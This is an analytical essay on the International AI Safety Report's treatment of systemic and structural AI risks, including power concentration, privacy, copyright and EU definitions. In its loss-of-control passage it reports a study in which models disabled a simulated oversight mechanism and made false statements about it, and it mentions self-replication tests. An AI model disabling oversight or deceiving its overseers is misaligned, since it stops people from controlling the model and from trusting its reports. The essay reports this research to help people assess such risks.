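Duplication can also confuse people. Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses the term whenever humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. An incident that engineers contain after a few days could count under the second definition but not the first, so a government that reads both could get conflicting answers about whether loss of control has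 happened yet.

It is too early to call the arrangement a failure. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described its July publication as initial work ahead of a first comprehensive report in 2027. Its next deadline is a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the website for its *Preliminary Report*. The panel also plans briefs on the environment and on child safety, though neither seems to have appeared yet. For now, the fullest account from either body of AI's environmental harms, or of copyright, is in the safety report of January 2025.

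### The political setting

Two political changes have made some people wonder whether the scientific argument fully explains the report's limited scope. The first came on 14 February 2025, when the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the institute's priorities as weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported objections from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute. Kyle said the institute's work wouldn't change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

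The institute's renaming matters because the institute has hosted the British part of the report's secretariat since the interim edition, as Bengio acknowledged in 2024, and the British Crown owns the 2026 edition. Planning for that edition began in the same month as the renaming, and the edition no longer has a section on bias.

Ministers publicly connected the report with the institute only to justify the institute's work. Kyle (2025) explained the institute's new name to the chair of the House of Commons science committee on 24 February. In a statement to Parliament dated the same day and reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government cited a warning in the report's 2025 edition that danger could come from AI models themselves, not just from people misusing them. The excerpts of these documents on the report and the institute's focus contain no request to change what the report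 covers.

The 2026 edition also matches the institute's new remit poorly. It has sections on jobs, human autonomy and unreliable outputs, though none is a priority for the institute. It dropped privacy, copyright and the environment, although the announcement of the new remit didn't mention them. Fraud and fake sexual images fit the remit well, but earlier editions had covered them before the institute was renamed. The writers also had full discretion over the content, at least formally.

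The other change was that the United States declined to back the new edition, as Bengio confirmed in February 2026. American officials had commented on earlier drafts but would not sign the final version, and the Department of Commerce, which had been named in the 2025 edition, didn't respond to a request for an explanation. Refusing to endorse a finished report can't have determined what went into it. American comments could have influenced the drafts, or the writers might have left out bias and the environment because they expected objections from an administration that had also withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement, but both explanations are guesses.

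There is no public evidence that the renaming of the institute or the American position caused the narrowing. If the narrower scope was meant to keep American support, it didn't work. The United States also opposed the UN panel's broader review, so scope doesn't seem to have been its main objection to international reviews of AI. According to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026), the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, and only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against.

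## The case for giving structural risks a central place

Some AI safety researchers worry more about topics that the International AI Safety Report never listed than about those it dropped. They fear that a few people or organisations will gain power nobody else can check, that people will slowly lose their influence over the economy and the state, or that competing companies and governments will take ever greater risks to stay ahead. None of these has had its own heading in the report's systemic category, even when the category held six topics.

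Researchers often call these structural risks. The usual account comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI*, by the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019).

### Accident, misuse and structure

In 2019, most people who wrote about AI risk divided it into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, like a self-driving car that misreads the road. In misuse, a person does something unethical with the system, such as making deepfakes to disrupt politics. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, when the chain of causes is often much longer and sometimes includes no misbehaving person or machine.

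They illustrate this with the First World War. According to one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways helped cause it, because their timetables interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. This made war more likely, even though many of the decisions that led to it were defensive. Historians still disagree about how much the railways mattered, but the example shows how a technology can do enormous harm even when it works as intended and nobody misuses it.

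A risk is structural when changing any one person's behaviour would leave it about as large as before. Accidents and misuse are different, because a more careful engineer might prevent an accident, and a would-be attacker who loses access to a system can't misuse it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

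Structural factors can also contribute to harms that look like ordinary accidents. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

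The Uber case also shows that the categories overlap, since somebody decided to turn off the brake. Most disasters probably involve a mixture of bad intentions, carelessness and bad incentives, so it is more useful to ask how structural causes contribute to each risk than to treat structural risks as a separate category. The word "structural" can also obscure a company's responsibility. In a discussion of the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the safety researcher Rohin Shah noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong.

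The International AI Safety Report's three groups of risks closely resemble this division, with systemic risks in place of structural ones. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention monopolistic markets, job losses and the erosion of privacy as possible structural harms, and the 2024 and 2025 editions covered all three. But the example they considered best developed was nuclear deterrence. If AI helped countries find each other's missiles and submarines, a government that feared losing its ability to retaliate might escalate first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. The report's systemic topics have always been closer to the economic examples than to this one.

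### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

A second distinction concerns how a catastrophe would unfold. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) divides existential risks, which could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, into "decisive" and "accumulative" ones. A decisive risk would come about through an abrupt, large-scale event. The standard example is a superintelligent AI system that seizes the world's resources to make paperclips. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

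Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. A healthier society could perhaps have survived the blackout, but in this one financial markets collapse and riots break out. People no longer trust what they hear, which makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

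One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the speed with which COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic is an imperfect example, because although it shows that a crisis can spread everywhere, the world recovered, and the hypothesis requires a permanent collapse.

Structural and accumulative risks overlap, but "structural" describes what causes a harm, while "accumulative" describes how it develops over time. A nuclear war that began because each side feared the other would destroy its missiles would be structural but sudden. Kasirzadeh's scenario is gradual, but it involves a lot of deliberate misuse, including the cyberattack that triggers the collapse.

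Bengio mentioned the distinction in the 2025 edition, but only as an example of related terminology in the caption to a diagram of loss-of-control scenarios. The diagram sorts the scenarios by whether AI systems actively undermine human control. In passive scenarios, people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to oversee properly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) separates how people lose control from how quickly they lose it. Much of the concern about structural risk involves losses that are both passive and slow, which the report has covered least.

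The distinction matters because the remedies differ. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends centralised controls like those on nuclear weapons. Accumulative risks call for many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for trouble spreading between banks. A government that read only about sudden catastrophes would have little reason to set up the second system. The 2026 edition does include a section on building societal resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from shocks, which would help against both kinds of risk.

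### The argument from severity

The case for covering structural risks starts from the idea that a report should choose its topics by how severe and how reversible the harm could be, as well as by evidence of present harm. Some structural risks could be extremely severe and very hard to reverse, and clear evidence of them may arrive late. The evidence dilemma describes this situation, so a report designed to help governments with the dilemma ought to assess these risks.

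Few people in the field would dispute the starting point. Bengio's *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs* asks whether the world should have a "plan B" against outcomes that include an unprecedented concentration of power, even if they are unlikely. The 2026 edition's definition of emerging risks also includes risks that are uncertain but could be severe.

The claim about severity is true of only some structural risks. Extreme concentration of power is probably the clearest case. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that people who gained such power would probably use their advantage in AI to keep it, so the harm could last a very long time. Job losses and monopolies are also structural, but governments can at least try to support workers and break up companies. The argument therefore supports covering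 particular topics rather than everything with a structural cause. The prediction that some harms would be irreversible could also be wrong.

The point about timing seems stronger. Safeguards with triggers agreed in advance work best for risks that produce a recognisable event. A slow transfer of decisions from people to machines may never produce one, because each step can look sensible by itself. Schools surprised by AI cheating could still change how they set exams, but noticing a problem late is much worse if people have already lost the power to change course.

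Taken alone, however, the argument would admit any scenario that is terrible enough, no matter how far-fetched. A scenario has to meet some minimum standard of plausibility, and the sceptics' best objection concerns that standard.

### Whether there is enough evidence to assess

A scientific synthesis summarises what researchers have found, and they have found almost nothing about how AI might gradually cause a society to collapse. Bengio and colleagues nearly made this objection in the 2026 edition's section on human autonomy. Citing Kasirzadeh's paper, they wrote that small losses of autonomy could accumulate across economic, political and social systems until they crossed a threshold. But they called such possibilities "highly speculative" and said that researchers lack methods for measuring them.

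Kasirzadeh answers a similar objection by arguing that complexity is a reason to monitor the whole system for early signs of trouble. This isn't fully convincing, because Kasirzadeh leaves finding the critical thresholds to other research. Without a rough idea of these thresholds, regulators could collect a lot of data and still not know how worried to be.

A better reply is that the International AI Safety Report already assesses a risk of this sort. Its 2026 edition has a full section on active loss of control, although Bengio and colleagues described the likelihood, nature and timing of that risk as "unusually ambiguous". They reported that some experts consider it implausible, and that there was too little evidence to tell whether the abilities and tendencies of current AI systems would ever lead to it. A footnote limits the section to active scenarios and refers readers to the section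 on autonomy, which is mostly about individual users, for passive ones.

Because data were scarce, Bengio and colleagues divided the risk of losing control into three parts that researchers can study separately. AI systems would need the capabilities to undermine control, a tendency to use them that way, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. In one laboratory study, models that had been told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In other tests, models could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves to new computers, such as passing identity checks. The length of the tasks that AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Governments could use these findings to decide what to monitor, but not to estimate the probability of losing control.

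Structural risks are harder to study this way because researchers can't run laboratory experiments on a parliament or a labour market. The evidence on active loss of control has also grown since February 2026, with the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, while no single event has added similar evidence on gradual collapse. But the section on active loss of control was useful partly because it came out before that incident.

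At least one paper has tried to divide up the society-wide risks in a similar way. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes seven ways AI could weaken democratic institutions. Its co-authors include Bengio and two of the report's senior advisers, Stuart Russell and Bernhard Schölkopf. One of its examples is the public comments that agencies invite before making decisions. Officials often treat the number of comments and the quality of their arguments as rough signs of how much the public cares. If anyone can produce a polished comment with AI, these signs lose their meaning, even when every comment comes from a real person and breaks no rules.

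Researchers could measure much of this, for example by counting comments and timing how long agencies take to process them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also propose simulations to test how institutions would cope. They argue that all seven problems are already visible to varying degrees. That is far from showing that any of them will become catastrophic, and the paper is a working draft. But their work suggests that a review could assess the early stages of some structural risks while admitting that nobody knows how likely the worst outcomes are. The 2026 edition did roughly this for active loss of control.

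### What safety researchers say about the category

Few safety researchers or organisations appear to have published an assessment of the systemic risk category itself. One contributor to LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers, called Bengio's 2024 edition "a pretty good summary of the state of the field" and about as close to an expert consensus as anyone was likely to get. The rest of the post mostly repeated the edition's key points.

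Complaints about neglect usually concern the whole field. Another LessWrong post, also called *Extreme power concentration*, says that far too few people work on the problem and names only three organisations that do, one of them the author's own. 80,000 Hours agrees that very few people focus on the power concentration that AI would cause. Interest seems to be growing. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on a paper about people's gradual loss of influence, praises that paper for showing how competition and structure contribute to other AI risks. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues come closest to criticising scope when they write that safety discussions have concentrated on sudden loss of control and catastrophic misuse.

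Bengio's writing gives society-wide risks, especially power concentration, more prominence than the report does. In *National and International Security in an AGI Context*, Bengio (2024) asked whether concentrated control of advanced AI could threaten democracy. According to an essay quoted in Journal of Democracy's *AI's High-Stakes Risks for Democracy*, a few people in control of superhuman AI would have "a level of power never before seen in human history". In slides from 2025 on the website of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system, Bengio listed "excessive concentration of economic and military power" among "slower systemic risks", along with the R&D divide.

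*Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, December 2025) named three new categories of catastrophic risk: destruction by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to AI systems. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, published less than two months later, has several sections on malicious use and one on loss of control, but none on concentration of power. For the launch, Bengio told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*) that using AI to protect monopolies, or to help politicians hold on to power, gets less media and public attention than it deserves. That July, he warned in an interview with GZERO Media (2026) that AI is developing faster than the institutions that oversee it.

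This needn't be a contradiction. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the International AI Safety Report, but its disclaimer states that the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair or any individual writer. A chair who kept personal priorities out of a shared scientific review would be doing the job properly. But the omission can't be attributed to a chair who considers the subject unimportant.

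### The 2026 writing group

A lack of expertise doesn't explain the omissions either. The 2026 edition's writing group had 24 members, and at least five of them, including Kasirzadeh, have written about structural risks. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, have studied how a small group could use AI to seize power. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud co-wrote the paper on gradual loss of influence praised in the rough notes.

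The list of contributors gives names and affiliations but doesn't show who drafted which section or proposed which topics. The five may have argued for more coverage and lost, or they may have agreed that the evidence was too thin for a consensus document. The main topics may have been settled before they joined, or the writers may have avoided a subject that would have required them to judge the governments and companies reviewing their drafts. The public record doesn't show which of these explanations, if any, is correct.

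## Whether copyright, privacy and structural risks belong in one category

A lawsuit over copied novels and an arms race between two governments don't obviously belong in the same category. Whether they do depends on what risks in a category should have in common, and people who write about "systemic risk" disagree about that. The International AI Safety Report classifies risks by where they come from, while EU law looks mainly at how large they are. Finance focuses on how failures spread, and researchers who study structural risk ask how AI changes incentives and institutions.

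### Four meanings of "systemic"

In the 2026 edition, a risk is systemic if it results from the widespread deployment of general-purpose AI, regardless of the size of the harm. A mild harm from mass use would be systemic under this definition, but a catastrophe that began inside one laboratory would not.

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act gives a longer definition. A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have "a significant impact on the Union market", either "due to their reach" or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on any of public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which includes the companies that build products on a model and the organisations that use those products.

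Most of the EU definition concerns scale, but the phrase "high-impact capabilities" adds a condition. It means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a harm that older models can cause just as easily is not systemic in EU law, however large it is. This condition closely resembles the emerging-risks rule in the 2026 edition. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's detailed guidance called the condition the core of the definition, and assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules on systemic risk. They also warned that the Act's cut-off, which is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, could soon cover hundreds of models.

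That guidance is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can follow to comply with the Act. It lists many examples for companies to consider, including risks to privacy, the environment and economic security, and risks from concentration of power. Copyright isn't on the list. The chapter specifies four systemic risks that every participating company has to address: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

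The International AI Safety Report doesn't class any of the four risks on the EU's short list as systemic. It puts weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. The EU's short list therefore has nothing in common with the two systemic risks in the report's 2026 edition, although both documents deal with the most advanced general-purpose AI.

In finance, systemic risk usually means the risk that interconnected failures could bring down an entire financial system, as Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) note in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. A bank that can't repay its debts may ruin the banks that lent to it, and a rush to sell one asset lowers its price for everyone else who holds it. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) used a game-theoretic model in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* and found that AI would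 make crises faster and more severe, partly because AI systems would use common data and act at great speed. Another cause was "strategic complementarities", which arise when one participant's move makes the same move more attractive to the others, as in a bank run.

Structural risk is about incentives and institutions. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, adds that AI and these incentives influence each other, because the rules that reward people and organisations also affect which AI they build next. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, has a similar category for harms where "no single agent is at fault".

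There may be no way to choose a single correct meaning of "systemic risk". *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that computer scientists, lawyers and risk engineers can legitimately model it in incompatible ways, and that regulators have no principled way to reconcile them. It also cites critics who think the AI Act's concepts of risk mostly concern individuals and organisations rather than whole systems, and who see the "systemic risk" label as a form of precaution under uncertainty. Some meanings may still sort the disputed topics more usefully than others.

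### Eight cases

The table applies the four tests to eight cases. A case passes the deployment test if the harm comes from mass use of general-purpose AI. It passes the scale test if the harm could seriously affect a large part of society or the economy. The scale test here leaves out the EU's condition about advanced capabilities. A case passes the test from finance if one failure causes others, and the structural test if the harm works by changing incentives or institutions. "If many" means that a single case fails but a very large number of similar cases could pass together. The answers are judgements, and several are debatable.

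| Case | Widespread deployment | Large scale | Spread through connected systems | Changed incentives or institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copyright dispute | No | If many | No | If many |
| A leak of personal data | If many | If many | No | If many |
| One faulty model used by many banks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Job displacement | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Dependence on AI companies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
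| Power concentration | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| An arms race | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |

Dependence on AI companies is the only case that passes every test outright. It grows as businesses and public services adopt the same few products. If a supplier has an outage, raises its prices or withdraws a model, all its customers are affected at once, and those that have reorganised their work around that supplier will struggle to leave. The 2025 edition covered much of this under market concentration.

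The faulty bank model comes close to being a structural risk. It starts with a malfunction, which counts against calling it structural, but the banks may all have bought the same model because it was the cheapest or because their competitors used it. An advisory report from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2025) says that errors in AI can be hard to detect and that people may rely on it too much, so a shared fault could go unnoticed for some time. Even without a fault, a crisis could occur if many banks' models were trained on the same data and all sold at the same moment, each for a sensible reason.

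Job displacement is systemic in every sense except, perhaps, the financial one. A company that replaces its staff with AI doesn't directly cause another company to fail or do the same, but some of the harm does spread, because competitors may feel pressure to follow and people who lose their jobs spend less.

Power concentration, gradual loss of human influence and an arms race all fit the criteria of scale and incentives well. Only gradual loss of influence clearly meets the International AI Safety Report's own test, which is whether a risk results from deployment. People could gradually lose influence only to AI that had taken over a large share of their work and decisions. But a small group might gain power with a model it never released, and an arms race more often causes hasty deployment than results from it. Including these two risks would be easier to justify under a different definition.

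Arms races score "partly" on connected systems because they resemble a bank run in one respect. Each side's move makes the same move more attractive to the other, a pattern Danielsson and Uthemann call strategic complementarity. The danger can spread this way without anything breaking, so someone who thinks of systemic risk only as a chain of failures would probably score arms races "no".

Adding the EU's condition about advanced capabilities would exclude several cases, because an old model can leak data or mislead a bank, and companies can become dependent on ordinary software. An arms race also fits poorly, because it is a relationship between competitors, while the definition refers to what models can do. The Code mentions concentration of power, but its examples include neither arms races nor gradual loss of influence.

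The Code also lists six features that count towards treating a risk as systemic. One is that the harm can arrive quickly, perhaps before anybody can respond, which makes slow risks less likely to qualify. Another is that the harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse, which makes them more likely to. A third is that the risk can set off chain reactions, so the EU's approach includes part of what "systemic" means in finance. Whether a risk qualifies depends on how a company weighs these features against one another.

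### Copyright and privacy are several problems each

"Copyright" can refer to the complaint that a developer copied an author's work without permission, or to the complaint that the model's output competes with the author. The copying happens before anyone uses the model, and would be just as wrong if nobody ever used it. On competition, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, who maintain a database of AI risks at MIT, point out in *The AI Risk Repository* (2024) that a model can be used to profit from an artist's style without unlawfully copying any particular work. If the model produces work in that style faster and more cheaply than people can, artists may lose their income.

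The second complaint passes the deployment test, because one person with an image generator can't put a profession out of work. But it is about job displacement, which the 2026 edition could cover in its labour section. Only the complaint about copying needs its own topic, and it fits the systemic category poorly. Copying would become a systemic risk only if it changed how people behave, for example if so many writers stopped publishing online that the public had less to read.

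Privacy is harder to classify. Suppose a chatbot reproduces a patient's address from its training data. Nobody intended this, and the fault lies in one model, so in the International AI Safety Report's terms it looks like a malfunction. If an attacker extracts the address with carefully written prompts, it looks like malicious use. Slattery and colleagues also mention Samsung employees who accidentally gave OpenAI confidential company information by using ChatGPT for help with code. That is closer to user error than to a malfunction or malicious use.

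Mass inference is different from all of these. A model can sometimes work out sensitive facts about people from their past conversations, even if they never stated those facts and its training data doesn't contain them. There is no leak to repair, because the model is working as intended. Mass surveillance used to require a lot of manual work, but machine learning can link and analyse large datasets with much less. If employers, insurers and police forces could all do this routinely, people might become more careful about what they read, say or ask a doctor. That would change how society works, even if no single inference did much harm.

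Slattery and colleagues use privacy to show how shared labels cause confusion. The word may refer to a model that leaks its training data or to freedom from government surveillance, which they call "very different risks". The 2025 edition discussed leaks and inference in one section under systemic risks. A more consistent arrangement would put leaks under malfunctions, deliberate extraction under malicious use, and only mass inference under systemic risks. This would also narrow the dispute over whether privacy is a systemic risk, since people who disagree may be thinking of different problems.

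### How other classifications divide the topics

The MIT repository gives some support to the older, broader category. For its March 2026 version, Slattery and colleagues collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents that classify AI risks, and sorted them by cause and, separately, into seven domains of harm with 24 subdomains. One domain, socioeconomic and environmental harm, contains power centralisation, inequality and jobs, the devaluation of human effort (including copyright), competition between developers or states, failures of governance, and environmental damage. Five of the six systemic topics of 2024 and 2025 therefore fit in this domain. The sixth, privacy, is in a separate domain with security flaws.

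Copyright and arms races share a heading in at least one serious classification, but this carries less weight given how Slattery and colleagues built it. They started from an existing taxonomy of harms from language models and revised it whenever risks from their database didn't fit. They added race dynamics and governance failure as new subdomains because these fit the broad domain but none of its existing subdomains. The grouping reflects the area of life in which the harms occur, and doesn't show that they have the same cause or need the same response.

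*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* has quite a different selection. Three of its eight contributors, Carina Prunkl, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Lucia Velasco, went on to help write the 2026 edition. Uuk and colleagues adopted the EU's legal definition and searched three academic databases. They found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 after removing duplicates. Three researchers independently screened these, checked 112 closely and kept 86. From them, the team derived 13 categories of systemic risk:

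- control, security and warfare
- democracy, governance, information and power
- discrimination, fundamental rights and the economy
- the environment, harms to non-humans and irreversible change

The team also listed 50 sources of risk, meaning factors that cause or contribute to harm. Separating these sources from the risks themselves helps with some difficult cases. Arms races fall under the security category, but "dangerous development races" between AI developers are listed as a source, as are dependence on providers and the dominance of a few models. The 2026 edition treats shared dependence on a few models in much the same way.

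Uuk and colleagues don't give copyright or privacy a category of its own, although they list surveillance among their 50 sources of risk, and privacy could fall under fundamental rights. The omission is only weak evidence that academics don't consider them systemic, because the search terms included "existential risk", "structural harm" and "societal impact", but not "copyright" or "privacy". The search would probably have missed a paper that discussed only authors' rights. Uuk and colleagues also describe their work as a rapid first review and didn't judge how plausible any of the risks were.

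The next table compares the two taxonomies with the 2025 edition. The percentages are the share of the MIT repository's source documents that mention each topic, and the last two columns show how Slattery and colleagues classified two of those documents.

| Topic in the MIT repository | Share of documents | 2025 edition | Uuk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss or inference of private information | 56% | Covered | Not covered |
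| Inequality and worse jobs | 44% | Covered | Covered |
| Power centralisation | 41% | Covered | Covered |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 34% | Not covered | Covered |
| Devaluation of human effort, including copyright | 32% | Covered | Not covered |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | Not covered | Covered |

In the table, the two documents match only on jobs and power. The 2025 edition covers topics that concern critics of present-day harms, while Uuk and colleagues cover those that concern researchers of structural risk. This may be partly because the International AI Safety Report surveys all kinds of risk, which left more room for harms to individuals. The comparison is weaker because Uuk and Peter Slattery worked on both taxonomies and the coding was not repeated to check for errors.

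A document can also count as covering a topic when it discusses only part of it. The repository's power topic includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so a document can qualify by discussing poor countries' lack of computing power without mentioning a seizure of political control. The percentages show only how often documents include a topic, and Slattery and colleagues didn't record how likely or severe each risk was. Competition appears in about a fifth of the documents and privacy in more than half, but this doesn't make privacy the greater danger. The average document covers only eight of the 24 subdomains, and nearly all documents leave out most of them.

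EU law has also produced inconsistent lists from a single definition of systemic risk. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a study of possible safeguards, divided the risks mentioned in the AI Act into four areas: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons and other threats to public health, and harmful bias. The Code's later list of four includes loss of control but not bias. Uuk and colleagues, using the same legal definition, concluded that systemic risks are usually cumulative and more like climate change than a sudden event, yet the Code's list includes several that could happen suddenly.

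### Reasons to keep the topics together

One reason for a single category is that the risks share some causes. A developer that copies much of the web obtains novels, personal details and an advantage over competitors that can't afford to do the same, so copyright disputes, privacy problems and the concentration of power can all begin with the same act. Slattery and colleagues observe that advanced AI takes computing power, expertise, money and data, which could leave the most valuable systems in the hands of a few companies or governments. Competition also links the risks, because a company that fears falling behind is less likely to ask permission.

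Some remedies would also help with several problems. If developers had to disclose their training data, authors could find out whether a company had used their books, and auditors could look for private information. But disclosure would do little to stop an arms race. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* groups risks by whether similar measures would reduce them, and finds that structural risks often each need "a bespoke approach". Partly for this reason, Google DeepMind's strategy concentrates on misuse and misalignment, though it adds that much of the same technical work is relevant to structural risks. If shared remedies were the main test, structural risks would hardly form a category of their own.

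A better argument is that small harms can add up. Uuk and colleagues say that subtle manipulation in political messages could change the result of an election without violating any one person's rights. Fake content online may similarly reduce general trust without hurting anyone in particular. A specialist who assesses such harms one at a time could reasonably call each of them minor, and nobody would notice their combined effect. Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk depends on the same idea.

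The "if many" answers in the table are all of this kind. But listing topics together in a report doesn't show what their harms add up to. That would require studying how the harms interact, for instance whether people who distrust the news also become less willing to share their medical data. A section on those interactions would be more useful for this purpose than a longer list of topics.

### Reasons to separate them

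The topics need different kinds of evidence. Researchers can test whether a model leaks personal data by trying to extract it, and they can look for job losses in national statistics. They must rely much more on history, theory and scenarios to study power concentration. Any overall statement about the strength of the evidence for "systemic risks" would therefore be almost meaningless.

Their time scales differ just as much. A leak takes seconds, a copyright case takes years, and a gradual loss of influence might take decades, so early-warning systems for the three would have little in common.

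Different authorities are also responsible for these risks. Courts settle copyright disputes, data-protection regulators investigate leaks, competition authorities deal with monopolies, and diplomats negotiate over arms. The EU already makes some of these divisions. According to the law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the safety and security chapter of the EU's code applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, but the copyright chapter applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, so even providers of models without systemic risk must have a copyright policy.

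These objections matter more for regulators than for a scientific review, because a report can discuss in one chapter topics that a government will assign to five ministries. The objections would also count against the 2026 edition's own category, which combines national employment statistics on labour with experiments on individual users' habits to study autonomy. If different evidence were enough to separate two topics, labour and autonomy would have to be separated too.

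### Which claims survive

Copyright disputes mostly don't qualify as systemic risks. They fail the deployment test, don't spread from one system to another, and meet the tests for scale or incentives only when there are very many of them. Whether they deserve attention is a separate question, and the 2025 edition could have made the same points about copyright in a chapter on how developers obtain their data.

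There is a good case for counting mass inference as a systemic privacy risk, but not single leaks, which had never fitted the category very well. Dropping privacy altogether in 2026 therefore removed a risk that fits the new definition of systemic risk.

The comparison supports the case for including structural risks more than critics might expect. Each of the three main topics that advocates raise passes the scale and incentives tests on its own. But the 2026 definition doesn't already require including all three, since arms races fail the deployment test and power concentration only partly passes it. Passing a test also doesn't make a harm likely, and the comparison doesn't address the objection that researchers know too little about these risks.

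Dependence on AI companies is systemic in all four senses but has no section in the category, which is further evidence that the new definition doesn't explain the new list.

A single category for all eight cases is also hard to defend. Only the scale test can cover them all, and it does so by adding small harms together. Measured that way, fraud, cyberattacks and biological weapons would also qualify, though the International AI Safety Report places them elsewhere. Scale is useful for deciding how much attention a risk deserves, but it doesn't distinguish one kind of risk from another.

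The category would probably be most coherent if it were based on changes in incentives and institutions. It would then include job displacement, dependence, power concentration, gradual loss of influence and arms races, and leave individual leaks and lawsuits to other chapters. However, incentives are harder to observe than deployment. Researchers can count a chatbot's users, but to show that a government acted differently because of AI, they would need to know what it would have done otherwise.

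## Power concentration

The International AI Safety Report has come closer to covering power concentration than any other structural risk that advocates want in the systemic category. Its 2025 edition had a section on market concentration, which is a different problem, since a government could solve either one without solving the other. The two are easy to confuse because both involve a few organisations that control a great deal.

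### Markets and power

Market concentration can do a lot of damage. If three companies sell nearly all the AI that a country's hospitals use, they could overcharge, and a fault in one product would disrupt many hospitals at once. But a regulator can still fine the companies, a court can hear the hospitals' complaints, and parliament can pass a law to break the companies up.

Suppose a president replaces the officials who audit ministries, count votes and command the police with AI systems that obey only the president. This would concentrate power even if the AI market were healthy and the government had bought the systems at a fair price from ten competing suppliers, because nobody would be left in those jobs who could refuse an illegal order.

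Market concentration can lead to power concentration. A company whose models run the tax office and the electricity grid could threaten to withdraw them if parliament tried to regulate it. In the 2025 edition's terms, market concentration would then be a risk factor for the worse problem of power concentration. But a remedy for market concentration can also increase power concentration. A government that merged all the leading AI companies into one national project would end their private market power, but it would give whoever controlled the project more power than any of the companies had before.

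### What the 2025 and 2026 editions cover

Much of the five-page 2025 section on market concentration explains why a few companies dominate. One reason is the cost of entry. Bengio cited estimates that training cost about $930 for the original transformer, the 2017 design behind most of today's language models, and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Once a company has paid for training, each extra query costs it very little, so the company with the most customers has the lowest average cost. Those customers also produce data that can improve its next model. Smaller developers often have to rent computing power, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together controlled 67% of the cloud market. Larger competitors also tend to buy the small companies that do well despite these obstacles.

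The International AI Safety Report says much less about what the dominant companies could do with their position. It says they are likely to make most of the important decisions about how AI is developed and used, which "raises questions" about governance, and notes that someone could deliberately exploit a single model's influence over many organisations. One sentence mentions the possible use of AI for "manipulation, persuasion, censorship and control by a few companies or governments", but the report doesn't explain how this might happen or how anyone could prevent it. The section's discussion of remedies and missing evidence is mostly about shared failures.

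The 2026 edition has no section on either kind of concentration, although the Indian minister's foreword lists concentration of power among the topics the report reviews. The report touches on the subject in several passages, but only while making other points.

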